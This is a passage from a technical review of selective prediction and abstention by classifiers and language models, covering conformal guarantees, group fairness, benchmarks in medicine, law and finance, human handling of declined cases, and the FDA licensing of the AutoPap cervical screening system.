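In the other test, Pugnana and colleagues gave the models images of random pixels, which a sensible selection rule would always reject. No method rejected them all on every one of the 20 image datasets. The best method, an ensemble that abstains when its networks' combined output is too uncertain, classified 22% of the random images on average. On one medical dataset of tissue images, most methods classified nearly all the random images.

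A confidence threshold can miss inputs unlike the training data, because a network can be highly confident about them. Catching them requires a separate check, called novelty rejection. A regulator could require this check alongside the error ceiling, since a hospital will eventually feed the model a corrupted file or a scan of the wrong body part.

### Rare outcomes

Abstention can also change which patients get an answer. Pugnana and colleagues looked at seven datasets in which one of two outcomes was much rarer. When the models answered 70% of cases, 11 of the 18 methods reduced the rare outcome's share of the answered cases to less than half its share of all cases. For example, if 10% of all patients had a disease, fewer than 5% of those who got an answer would have it. The model would look accurate mainly because most of its answers were for healthy people.

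A model that abstains mostly on sick patients may be acceptable in screening, because those patients go to a doctor. But Pugnana and colleagues warn that this pattern could bias the people who take over. If a lending model mostly declines to decide on bad applicants, loan officers may start to treat a referral as a sign that the applicant is bad.

Prediction sets can also fall far short of their target for cases with a rare outcome. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) measured this in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, using 15 datasets from finance, healthcare, industry and other fields. They combined seven types of model with three ways of adjusting the probabilities and ran each combination ten times on each dataset, for 3,150 runs in all. With a 90% target and a single cut-off, the sets contained the true outcome for only 30.5% of cases with the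 rare outcome. Using a separate cut-off for each outcome raised this to 92.2%.

The worst case was a dataset of truck records, only 1.7% of which are failures. With a single cut-off, the sets from one type of model included fewer than 1% of the real failures, compared with 57.7% of credit card defaults, which are far more common.

Separate cut-offs raised the share of cases without a single clear answer, which go to a human reviewer, from 12.5% to 38.3%. Singh and colleagues argue that the extra work is worthwhile when missing a rare case costs ten times as much as a false alarm, but their cost figures are hard to rely on because the paper gives two different average costs, 0.510 and 0.340, for the same method without abstention. The coverage results do not depend on these costs, but they come from random splits of each dataset, so they show only how separate cut-offs perform when the data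 have not changed.

### Groups of people

An average can hide differences between groups of people as well as between outcomes. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found that abstention raised average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell as the model abstained more often.

Their explanation uses margins. A case's margin is the model's confidence in its answer, made negative if the answer is wrong. With a confidence threshold of τ, the model declines every case with a margin between −τ and τ. A group benefits if this removes a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

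Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients belong to a group whose margins follow a bell curve centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The other 100 belong to a group with a curve of the same shape centred on −0.25. If the model always answers, it is right for about 84% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one. With the threshold τ set to 1, it answers for 52% of the larger group and is right for 96% of those patients. It answers for 33% of the smaller group, and its accuracy there falls to 32%. Accuracy across all answered cases still rises from 80% to 91%.

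Raising the confidence threshold lowers accuracy for the smaller group because most of the model's confident answers about that group are wrong. The higher threshold keeps those mistakes and removes less confident answers that were more often right. Confident mistakes like these can occur when a model has learned a shortcut. For example, a model that treats a chest drain as the sign of a collapsed lung will be confidently wrong about patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain yet.

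The accuracy gap can widen even when both groups benefit from abstention. If the smaller group's curve were centred on 0.1, its accuracy would rise from 54% to 58%, while the larger group's would still rise from 84% to 96%. The gap would grow from 30 points to 38. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they trained the models to be about equally accurate across groups beforehand. A regulator could therefore check each group's accuracy without abstention before relying on a threshold to make the model safe.

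Studies of fairness don't always measure what a certificate would need. Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, tested a classifier built on Google's Derm Foundation model, which turns images of skin into numerical features. They used 23,254 images, mostly of white patients, and 12,209 images from a hospital serving Asian patients. The prediction sets had a coverage target of 80%. In the first collection, most sets contained one or two answers, and the correct answer was among the two most likely for 80% to 100% of cases in each age range, for both men and women.

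Bhattacharyya and colleagues present this as a measure of fairness, but they do not report set coverage by age or sex. Short sets don't show that coverage is adequate, because an overconfident model also produces them. The second collection has no records of age or sex, so it can't be used to check coverage for these groups.

They also trained one model on both collections together. On the collection from mostly white patients, it classified about 72% of images correctly, against 70% for a model trained on that collection alone. But for squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the joint model's accuracy on the same collection was 21%, against 71% for the separate model. The comparison is rough, since the joint model was of a different type and had fewer conditions to choose from. Still, a company that reported only overall accuracy would have presented the change as an improvement.

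### From test failures to failure rates

A regulator would also want to know how often certified models fail in ordinary use. These tests cannot show that, because the researchers chose which changes to test. Lee chose the start of a pandemic, and the losses were 6 to 143 times smaller when Lee repeated the test on ordinary years, with training data from 2018 and test data from late 2019. Mehrtens and colleagues deliberately held back data from two clinics, whereas a careful manufacturer might have collected calibration data at both before selling to them.

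The bias can also go the other way, because public datasets can be easier than real use. They contain cases that someone has already cleaned and labelled, while a working hospital has broken scanners, missing records and patients whom studies would have excluded.

Estimating a failure rate would require drawing a random sample of models in use and checking a sample of each one's answers against the true outcomes. A register of licensed devices could supply the list of models. Labeling the answers would be the main expense. If 100 models each needed the minimum of 299 answered cases for a 1% ceiling, experts would have to establish the truth in 29,900 cases.

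## Tests of abstention by language models in medicine, law and finance

Checking answers takes even more work when a language model writes them. Most of the models in the earlier tests chose from a fixed list, so an expert could record one correct label per case and a computer could count the errors. A model that summarizes a patient's notes or answers a legal question can phrase a correct answer in many ways, and its answer can be partly wrong.

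### What is harder with generated text

A test of abstention needs a definition of error. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that "London" and "Paris" are equally good answers when a user asks for a European capital. A comparison with a single reference answer would mark one of them wrong. For outputs that are partly right, Kotte (2026) uses a loss between 0 and 1 in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*. If a model lists ten names from a contract, of which eight are correct, and misses two others, then 80% of the listed names are right, the model has found 80% of the right names, and the loss is 0.2. With this loss, a 10% ceiling on average risk doesn't mean that 90% of the documents are free of errors.

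A second language model often grades the replies, and its mistakes can outnumber the errors that a 1% ceiling allows the tested model, as with the model that sorted replies for Kirichenko and colleagues. In Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the main grader agreed with carefully checked labels on 97.1% of 240 replies. At that rate, it would misjudge about 29 replies in 1,000, while a 1% ceiling allows 10 errors in 1,000.

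Confidence is also harder to measure. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word, so the probability of the whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, whether or not it is right. Kotte found that average confidence ranged from 74% to 97% across eight datasets, while average loss ranged from 3% to 80%. The best general-purpose score came from sampling ten more answers and counting how many matched the original. On trivia questions, this score was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for random scoring.

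A supplier can change the model after certification, and even a small change to its instructions can matter. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain when it was unlikely to be right. With a stated confidence threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of questions. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised its answer rate to at least 93%. A certificate therefore has to cover a specific version of the model, with its exact instructions and settings.

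### Agreement among sampled answers

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues turn agreement into an abstention rule:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Ask the model which of them mean the same thing. Pick the answer with the most matches, and use the number of matches as its score.
3. Return that answer if its score reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstain.
4. Set the threshold with n calibration questions. Choose the lowest one for which (wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the target α, counting abstentions as zero errors.

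With 499 calibration questions and a 5% target, conformal risk control allows the model at most 24 wrong answers on those questions. The method works here because raising the threshold for answering cannot increase the number of wrong answers.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declined, as in SCoRE's marginal deployment risk. A model that answers one question in ten could therefore meet a 5% target even if half of its answers were wrong.

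The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration samples. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe a method that gives 95% confidence by splitting the calibration data into three parts, finding a threshold on each and keeping the strictest, but this raises the ceiling to about 2.7 times the target. A manufacturer would do better to treat the number of matches as an ordinary confidence score and apply the binomial bound to the answered cases.

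In tests with Google's Gemini Pro, the method kept errors within the chosen limits. It abstained much less often than methods based on word probabilities when answers were long, and about as often when they were short. Checking whether sampled answers agree cannot detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. Such errors still count in the calibration data, so the bound holds, but the model may have to withhold many good answers to meet it.

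### Removing doubtful claims

Conformal factuality, which Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced in 2024, shortens an answer instead of withholding it. The method splits each answer into claims and gives each one a confidence score. Experts mark every claim in a set of calibration answers as true or false, and the method records the highest score of any false claim in each answer. With 99 calibration answers and a target error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest of these scores. The method then keeps only the claims in a new answer that score above the cut-off.

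The highest-scoring false claim in the new answer scores at or below the cut-off at least 90% of the time, by the rank argument for prediction sets. In those cases, every remaining claim is true.

The guarantee does not cover what the method removes. An answer about a painkiller might keep the correct dose but lose the warning about kidney disease because the model was less sure of the warning. An answer also counts as a success if every claim has been removed. With a 10% target, if 40% of answers come back empty, up to 16.7% of the rest (10 in 60) could still contain a false claim. A regulator would need to limit empty answers and harmful omissions separately.

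### How much a model has to decline

Before choosing any of these methods, a manufacturer can work out whether its target is realistic. Kotte gives a minimum abstention rate that no method can avoid. Let μ be the average loss if the model answers everything, α the target among answered cases, M the largest possible loss and φ the answer rate. The answered cases contribute at most αφ to the average loss, and the declined cases would have contributed at most M(1 − φ). Therefore

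μ ≤ αφ + M(1 − φ),

which rearranges to

abstention rate = 1 − φ ≥ (μ − α)/(M − α).

When picking out names of people, places and organizations in news articles, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.24 per document, and one with 3 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.42. The largest possible loss on a document is 1. To reduce the average loss on the remaining documents to 0.10, the larger model must decline at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of documents, and the smaller model at least 0.32/0.90, or 35.6%. For example, the larger model's total loss on 1,000 documents would be 240. Declining 156 of them would remove at most 156 units of loss, leaving at least 84 units over 844 documents, an average of just under 0.10.

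For answers that are either right or wrong, the formula gives a point on Rabanser and Papernot's ideal curve, where the model declines only cases it would have got wrong. Real confidence scores do much worse. The table compares the minimum with the share of cases that models declined in Kotte's original run, using the best confidence score for each task.

| Model size and task | Target | Minimum abstention | Observed abstention |
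|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, names in news | 10% | 35.6% | 93% |
| 14 billion, names in news | 10% | 17.8% | 99% |
| 14 billion, trivia | 10% | 26.7% | 99% |
| 14 billion, trivia | 15% | 22.4% | 35% |
| 14 billion, trivia | 20% | 17.5% | 27% |

The observed figures are only a rough guide, because Kotte later corrected the procedure's threshold search. After the correction, no combination of score and bound could certify a 10% target on either task, even for the 72-billion-parameter model.

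The corrected study covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets from 5% to 20%. The most powerful of three statistical bounds certified 80 of them, and none of the 80 exceeded its target on the test data. Certificates were easiest to obtain for extracting labelled fields from documents, a task similar to data entry at a bank. Average loss on this task was only 3%, but the documents followed templates, which probably made them easier to process than real financial filings.

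Certificates also failed when the data changed. In 16 combinations, Kotte calibrated models on one dataset and used them on another, for example news articles and then social media. The loss among answered cases exceeded the 10% target in 14 of them, both with a fixed threshold and with Gibbs and Candès's adaptive method. On trivia, the 14-billion-parameter model got 44% of its answers wrong after the move to a harder set of questions. A monitor that allowed answers only while there was statistical evidence of safety never exceeded the target, but it needed the correct answers for declined cases as well as answered ones.

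The minimum abstention rate falls as models improve, and it is zero once μ is no higher than α. A model that is wrong 5% of the time would have to decline at least 4% of cases to meet a 1% ceiling, and 4% would be enough only if the manufacturer could pick out cases the model would get wrong. The high minimums for these small models are therefore a poor guide to the minimums for current frontier models.

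### Medical examination questions

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAbstain, a benchmark that tests whether medical models can detect when they lack the information to answer. It uses 1,007 questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing examinations, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. Each question has four versions: the original, one with "abstain" as an extra option, one without a key fact, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model, selected the fact to remove.

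The researchers tested open models from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and four GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. All date from 2024 or 2025. They measured each model's uncertainty by the size of its prediction sets, which had a 90% coverage target and were calibrated on 30% of the questions.

Neither larger models nor models trained to follow instructions consistently abstained better. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. In "thinking" mode, the Qwen models were slightly more accurate but abstained slightly less. Adding the option to abstain raised uncertainty far more than removing a key fact did.

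That last result is partly an artefact of the extra option, which lengthens the list of possible answers. A prediction set can therefore grow even if the model is no better at recognising what it doesn't know. In one test, GPT-4.1-nano's average set grew by exactly one answer, from 5.71 to 6.71. Models were also told that one option was correct and asked to make their best effort to select it, which may have discouraged abstention.

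Using step-by-step reasoning without worked examples, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 56% of complete AMBOSS questions and 66% of those missing a key fact, so it barely distinguished between them. Llama 3.1-8B abstained on 1.4% and 3.0%, respectively. The GPT models never abstained on AMBOSS, but several of their results are identical across different versions of the questions, which suggests a recording problem.

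Machcha and colleagues also asked people to judge a sample of 49 questions with missing facts, using answers from the Qwen family of models. The judges thought a clinician should abstain on 38 of them. The models abstained on seven, and the judges agreed with five of those abstentions. The models therefore abstained on only 13% of the questions where the judges thought a clinician should, and answered the other 33.

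### Legal research and financial filings

In law, the best-known measurements come from Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues, who tested commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and published the final study in 2025. The tools searched legal databases before answering, and they gave false or wrongly sourced information on 17% to 33% of questions. These scores are now out of date, but they illustrate a lasting problem with how people report such results.

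One of the tools, Ask Practical Law AI, had one of the lowest error rates per question asked, with false information on slightly more than 17% of all questions. However, it also refused or gave an incomplete response on more than 60%, so it fully answered fewer than 40%. More than four in ten of those full answers were false or wrongly sourced. A buyer who compared the tools by errors per question asked would have missed the high error rate among full answers.

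Reports on financial question answering can combine wrong answers and refusals in a single figure. *FinanceBench*, a 2023 test by Pranab Islam and colleagues, uses questions about company filings. Its headline result was that GPT-4 Turbo with a search system answered wrongly or refused on 81% of questions. A regulator would need the two rates separately, because a wrong figure can cost an investor money, while a refusal causes some delay. GPT-4 Turbo is long outdated, but a test of any newer model could combine the rates in the same way.

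### Tests that reward guessing

Scoring rules may also explain why models guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, points out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has even a 5% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.05 points on average and abstaining scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers who train and select models for high scores would therefore favour guessing.

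The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is positive only if p is above t. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam. At a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). The paper argues that this scoring belongs in the main benchmarks, because developers chasing high scores there have little reason to care about a separate test of hallucination.

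The final version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), includes a trial of whether four frontier models follow such a rule when told about it. According to Moon, all four abstained more as the target rose, yet at targets of 75% and 90% each scored worse than a model that never answered. They still answered too many questions that they were likely to get wrong.

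Moon then tested the proposal on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was right, the target barely affected whether they gave that answer.

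These results don't refute the argument about incentives, since developers had not trained most of these models under the proposed scoring. Moon trained one model on questions with stated targets, but it failed to apply new targets consistently. For a certificate, it is safer to keep the threshold outside the model, where an auditor can check it. Moon tried this by asking each model whether its answer was correct and using labelled data to convert the response into a probability. At a target of 50%, this worked better than the instruction to abstain. But when the labelled data came from a different set of questions, it could do worse than never answering.

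### Stopping partway through an answer

A model that reasons at length can also abstain before it finishes. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (*Knowing When to Quit*, 2026) train a small network to read the model's internal activity after each word and estimate the chance that the final answer will be right. If the estimate falls below a chosen value, the model stops and passes the question to a fallback. That value represents the fallback's worth relative to a right answer.

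They prove that if the chance of success is known exactly, this rule does at least as well as never abstaining. The rule can do worse than a single check at a fixed later point, but only when a line of reasoning that looked hopeless would have recovered by then. In practice the chance of success has to be estimated, so the proof doesn't bound the error rate.

The tests used mathematics problems, for which a computer can check the final answer. On a set of olympiad problems, Qwen2.5 was right 43% of the time when it answered everything. When it declined 90% of the problems, it was right on 91% of the rest, compared with 75% for the best alternative method. Stopping early also saved much of the computation that wrong answers would have used.

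A hospital could not simply copy this method, because the small network needs access to the model's internal activity, which suppliers of commercial models rarely provide, and must be trained on many answers already marked right or wrong. Once the stopping rule is fixed, the manufacturer could apply the binomial bound to the completed answers. But the olympiad model declined nine problems in ten and was still only 91% accurate on the rest, an error rate nine times what a 1% ceiling allows.

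## Experiments with people who take over the cases a model declines

None of these tests counted the cases the model declined. In a clinic, someone still has to decide those cases, and a certificate on the model does not limit that person's mistakes.

### The error rate of the whole arrangement

With φ for the answer rate, R for the selective risk and H for the human error rate on the declined cases, the total error rate is

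T = φ · R + (1 − φ) · H.

In the running example, the model makes 7 errors and the radiologist makes 30, so T is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.7%. Incident reports that covered only the model's errors would miss 30 of the 37. If the model made no errors in its answers, T would still be 3%.

Whether 3.7% is an improvement depends on how well people would do without the model. Suppose radiologists reading all 1,000 scans would make 40 errors (4%), with 30 on the 300 hard scans and 10 on the 700 easier ones. The model makes 7 errors on the easier scans, so it prevents three errors if the radiologists still misread 30 of the scans it declines. If they misread 34 instead, the total rises to 41 and the clinic would have been better off without the model, although the model's selective risk is still 1%. The benefit therefore depends on whether people decide declined cases as well as they would have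 if they had read every scan themselves.

### Learning to defer

A threshold on the model's confidence ignores how good the fallback is. Learning to defer takes this into account by training the model to minimize T directly. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the best possible rule, which is to pass a case to the expert when

P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x).

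Chow's rule decides whether to decline a case using only the model's chance of being right, while learning to defer also considers the human's. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of being right about a scan and the radiologist has a 70% chance. Under learning to defer, the model would answer. Under a strict ceiling on selective risk, it would usually decline and leave the scan to the radiologist, which raises the chance of a mistake from 20% to 30%. A regulator who caps selective risk can therefore increase the total number of errors.

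The usual training method, which Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020, gives the network an extra output for "defer". Training raises this output on cases that the expert got right. The method therefore needs cases with both the true label and the expert's answer, and a newly hired radiologist has no such record. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) covers teams of experts, but its analysis doesn't allow for missing expert answers or for experts who are unavailable or whose behaviour changes.

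Experts' performance can change within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their method tracks the expert's recent results and gives the model more cases as the expert tires. When they replayed the recorded answers of three people who had labelled small photographs, total accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a method that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. In their chest X-ray test, they simulated the radiologist and deliberately exaggerated the fatigue, so the results don't show how much a real hospital would gain. A rule that changes during the day changes which cases the model answers, so a bound computed for a fixed threshold would no longer apply.

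### What the screen shows when the model declines

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether the message that accompanies a declined case affects people's accuracy. The task was to decide whether a photograph from a wildlife camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model declined about 1% of the photographs. Its predictions were right for 97.8% of the photographs it answered and 57.7% of those it declined.

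Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online and gave each 80 photographs that the model had declined, chosen so that its prediction was wrong for half. Each photograph came with no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the note and the prediction. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with only the note. The researchers suggest that the note led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder.

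Showing people the model's prediction reduced their accuracy. When shown on its own, the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People and the model tended to find the same photographs difficult, so people often already agreed with the right predictions. On photographs the model got wrong, people were close to guessing and easier to mislead. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) proves more generally that whether a team outperforms both of its members depends on how their errors are correlated as well as on how accurate each one is. It also finds that current models don't naturally meet the conditions necessary for this on forecasting tasks.

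The same experiment shows why the formula should not use an expert's average accuracy. Individual volunteers who had labelled a broader sample of these photographs were right about 96% of the time, which suggests an H of 4%, but people's error rate on the declined photographs was around 40%. The two groups were different people, so some of the gap may reflect skill, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain by skill alone.

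Doctors responded less well to abstention. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or none of them, and the clinicians chose treatments. They decided three cases alone and then six with a model. For about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, the system withheld its wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the conditions for which the system withheld a prediction or would have done so.

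| Treatment decisions | No model | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed, among patients who needed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary, among patients who did not | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions returned unnecessary treatments to about their original level, but clinicians still missed more of the treatments that patients needed. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, although the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Every clinician worked without the model first, so fatigue may also have contributed.

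If the fall in accuracy is real, wrong decisions rose by nearly a fifth, from 38% to 45%. The same proportional rise in the running example would increase the radiologist's errors from 30 to 35 or 36. The clinic would then make 42 or 43 errors in total, compared with 40 without the model. The tasks are very different, but a change too small to confirm in a study of 259 clinicians could eliminate the benefit of a certified model.

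A difference between the tasks may explain why the deferral message helped in the wildlife experiment but apparently did harm in the clinical one. The wildlife task had a single yes-or-no question, so when the model deferred, there was no other prediction on the screen. A clinician might see predictions for pneumonia and heart failure next to a deferral on COPD. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The visible predictions may also have come to mind more easily.

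The studies also used different baselines. Bondi and colleagues compared the message with no message in a survey about an AI assistant, while the clinicians' baseline came before they had heard of the model. Experience with decision-support software may also matter. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used it and by 2 points among those who had, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. Neither study compared full and partial abstention on the same task, so it remains unclear why their results differed.

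The table also shows that clinicians trusted the model too much, since their accuracy fell by 12 points when they saw the mostly wrong predictions. Abstention could make this worse in the cases a model answers, because doctors may assume that any answer it gives is safe. The experiment could not test this because the researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, whereas a real abstention rule would let some confident mistakes through. If doctors review the model's answers, R in the formula has to be the error rate after their review. They may catch some of the model's 7 errors, but they may also overrule correct answers.

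### Prediction sets as advice

On a difficult case, the model could give the expert a prediction set instead of leaving them without help. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such sets in a preregistered randomized trial with 450 people. The tasks were to name objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identify emotions in online comments and classify names in sentences. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers and 50 saw conformal sets with about the same coverage as the top-three sets.

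Among the participants, those who saw conformal sets were the most accurate on all three tasks. On the emotion task they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who saw the model's top three answers. The sets did not consistently save time. But the model alone was right 67.2% of the time on the emotion task, and it also classified names more accurately than people with conformal sets. On those two tasks, an organization would have made fewer errors by letting the model answer every case.

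The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. A selective classifier would probably have answered those cases itself, so the trial is weaker evidence for using sets on declined cases. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also points out that the theory doesn't specify how people should use a longer set. A doctor who sees "B or D" doesn't know which is more likely, and might reasonably ignore the set if a patient's history suggests A.

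A follow-up with 600 people, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), found that the benefits were unequal. In one task, participants guessed people's occupations from photographs. Ordinary conformal sets raised the odds of a right answer by 34% for photographs of younger people and by 8% for those of older people. The researchers then calibrated the sets separately for each age group to equalize coverage. These sets raised the odds by 37% for younger people and lowered them by 9% for older people, though that drop could be chance. Equalizing coverage also widened the gap between groups in the other two tasks, which used biographies and voice recordings.

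The likely reason is that some groups got longer sets, which are less helpful. The model was less accurate for these groups, so it needed longer sets to reach the same coverage. In the occupation task, the largest difference in average length between groups grew from 0.75 answers to 3.16. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set size instead, which *Beyond Procedure* (2026) develops further. But sets of equal length would leave out the right answer more often for the groups for which the model is less accurate. Equal coverage does not guarantee equal benefit, so a regulator concerned about fairness would have to measure the accuracy of people's final decisions in each group.

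### Sets that a person and a model build together

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, reverse the order. The person first lists the plausible answers, and the model then removes unlikely ones and adds others. The method has two targets:

P(final set omits the truth | person listed it) ≤ ε;
P(final set contains the truth | person missed it) ≥ 1 − δ.

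The method sets one cut-off using calibration cases where the person's list contained the correct answer and another using those where it did not. The rank argument for conformal prediction then applies to each kind of case separately.

In a test with distorted photographs, the two labels that people chose most often included the right one 80% of the time. The joint sets included it 90% of the time and averaged only 1.49 labels. The model's own sets averaged 1.65 labels for about the same coverage. But the researchers built the human lists from existing labels, so the people who provided them had no chance to react to the model.

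In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to each estimate the number of shapes in 20 cluttered pictures. For each picture, participants gave a range of three numbers, saw the model's set and then revised their range. The method adjusted its cut-offs after each picture, much as Gibbs and Candès's adaptive method does, and kept its error rates near their targets even as new participants arrived.

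The researchers tried three combinations of targets. With one, people whose range contained the right number abandoned it in 5.1% of trials when the model's set included it and in 35.3% when the set left it out. With another, people who had missed the right number recovered it in 35.8% of trials when the set included it and in 6.4% when it did not. Some of these differences may arise because the model failed on harder pictures. The guarantee covers only the model's set, and with the second combination people still failed to adopt the right number in almost two thirds of the trials where they had missed it and the set included it.

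### Hard cases and limited time

A high answer rate can also overstate how much work a model saves, because people may need longer for the cases it declines. Bondi and colleagues estimated that a person needs 5 to 10 seconds for a declined photograph and 1 second for an easy one. If the clinic's declined scans take five times as long as the others, the 300 declined scans take 1,500 units of time and the other 700 take 700. A model that answers 70% of the scans then saves only 32% of the radiologists' time. The wildlife model declined so few photographs that it cut human work from 302 hours a month to at most 3.

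Distribution shift can add to the workload without warning. If new equipment lowers the answer rate from 70% to 60%, the radiologists receive 400 scans instead of 300, a third more. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems in which the penalty for passing on another case depends on how busy the experts already are. A fixed confidence threshold doesn't change with the length of the queue, so H could rise just as the model starts declining more cases.

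Each participant's task in these experiments was short; the clinicians' survey, for example, took about 20 minutes. The results therefore can't show what happens to radiologists who read only difficult scans for years, or whether they would lose the skill to notice when the model is wrong about an easy one.

### Measuring the combined error

A rule meant to protect patients would have to require the hospital to measure T while its own staff use the model at their normal workload. Old records of human decisions are not enough, because the people who made them were not responding to a model's abstentions. The hospital could draw a random sample of cases, both answered and declined, and establish the right answer for each. If it found 37 errors in 1,000 cases, the binomial bound would give a ceiling of about 4.8% on the total error rate with 95% confidence, provided the errors are independent.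 It should also count missed diseases and false alarms separately, since abstention increased only one kind of error among the clinicians.

Showing that the model helps is much harder. A trial would need about 65,000 cases with the model and another 65,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the total error rate from 4% to 3.7% at the usual 5% significance level. A regulator could instead require evidence that the total error rate is no more than one percentage point higher than before, which would take about 2,700 cases in each group. The manufacturer can't produce that evidence alone, because the result depends on the hospital's staff, its screens and the time it allows for each case.

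## Medical devices licensed to decide only some cases

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed a selective system called AutoPap after a trial that compared the machine and staff working together against ordinary practice. AutoPap reads Pap smears, which are slides of cervical cells checked for cancer and its early signs. Regulators have since licensed selective systems for eye disease and chest X-rays on quite different terms.

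### AutoPap and the slides nobody reads

NeoPath built AutoPap to rank slides by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells. In September 1995 the FDA approved it only for quality control, to recheck slides that technicians had already passed as normal. NeoPath then asked to let the machine clear some slides before anyone had looked at them. According to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*, an FDA advisory panel recommended against this in September 1996 and called for prospective studies comparing AutoPap with conventional review.

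Wilbur, Prey and colleagues (1998), in *The AutoPap System for primary screening in cervical cytology*, describe a trial that compared AutoPap-assisted screening with the usual procedure. Laboratories first followed the usual procedure, in which a technician screened every slide and a second person rechecked a random 10%. AutoPap then ranked the same slides. The laboratories archived about 25%, the lowest-ranking slides, as normal, and technicians screened the rest knowing each slide's score. A second person rechecked about 15%, the highest-ranking slides. Where the two procedures gave different results, a further review established the right answer.

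The AutoPap procedure found more abnormal slides at each grade tested and had better specificity. In January 1998 the panel reversed itself and unanimously recommended approval with conditions, and the FDA approved the new use that May.

Because the further review covered only disagreements, the trial could not detect an abnormality that both procedures missed. Such misses affect both procedures equally, so the comparison is still fair, but the trial didn't establish how often the slides AutoPap cleared were abnormal. The result also doesn't show that leaving a quarter of slides unread is harmless in itself. The AutoPap procedure also replaced a random recheck with a larger one aimed at the most suspicious slides, which could have found enough extra disease to offset some missed in the unread quarter.

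The FDA's statement of the approved use, reproduced in beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), allows AutoPap to clear up to 25% of the slides it processes successfully, requires it to select at least 15% for a second manual review, and bars laboratories from using it on slides they have designated "high risk". The 25% limit caps how often AutoPap may answer, whereas theorists of selective prediction usually worry about models that answer too little. NeoPath's chief executive, Alan Nelson, told The Dark Report (1998) that the company had deliberately asked for less than the highest share it thought AutoPap could handle.

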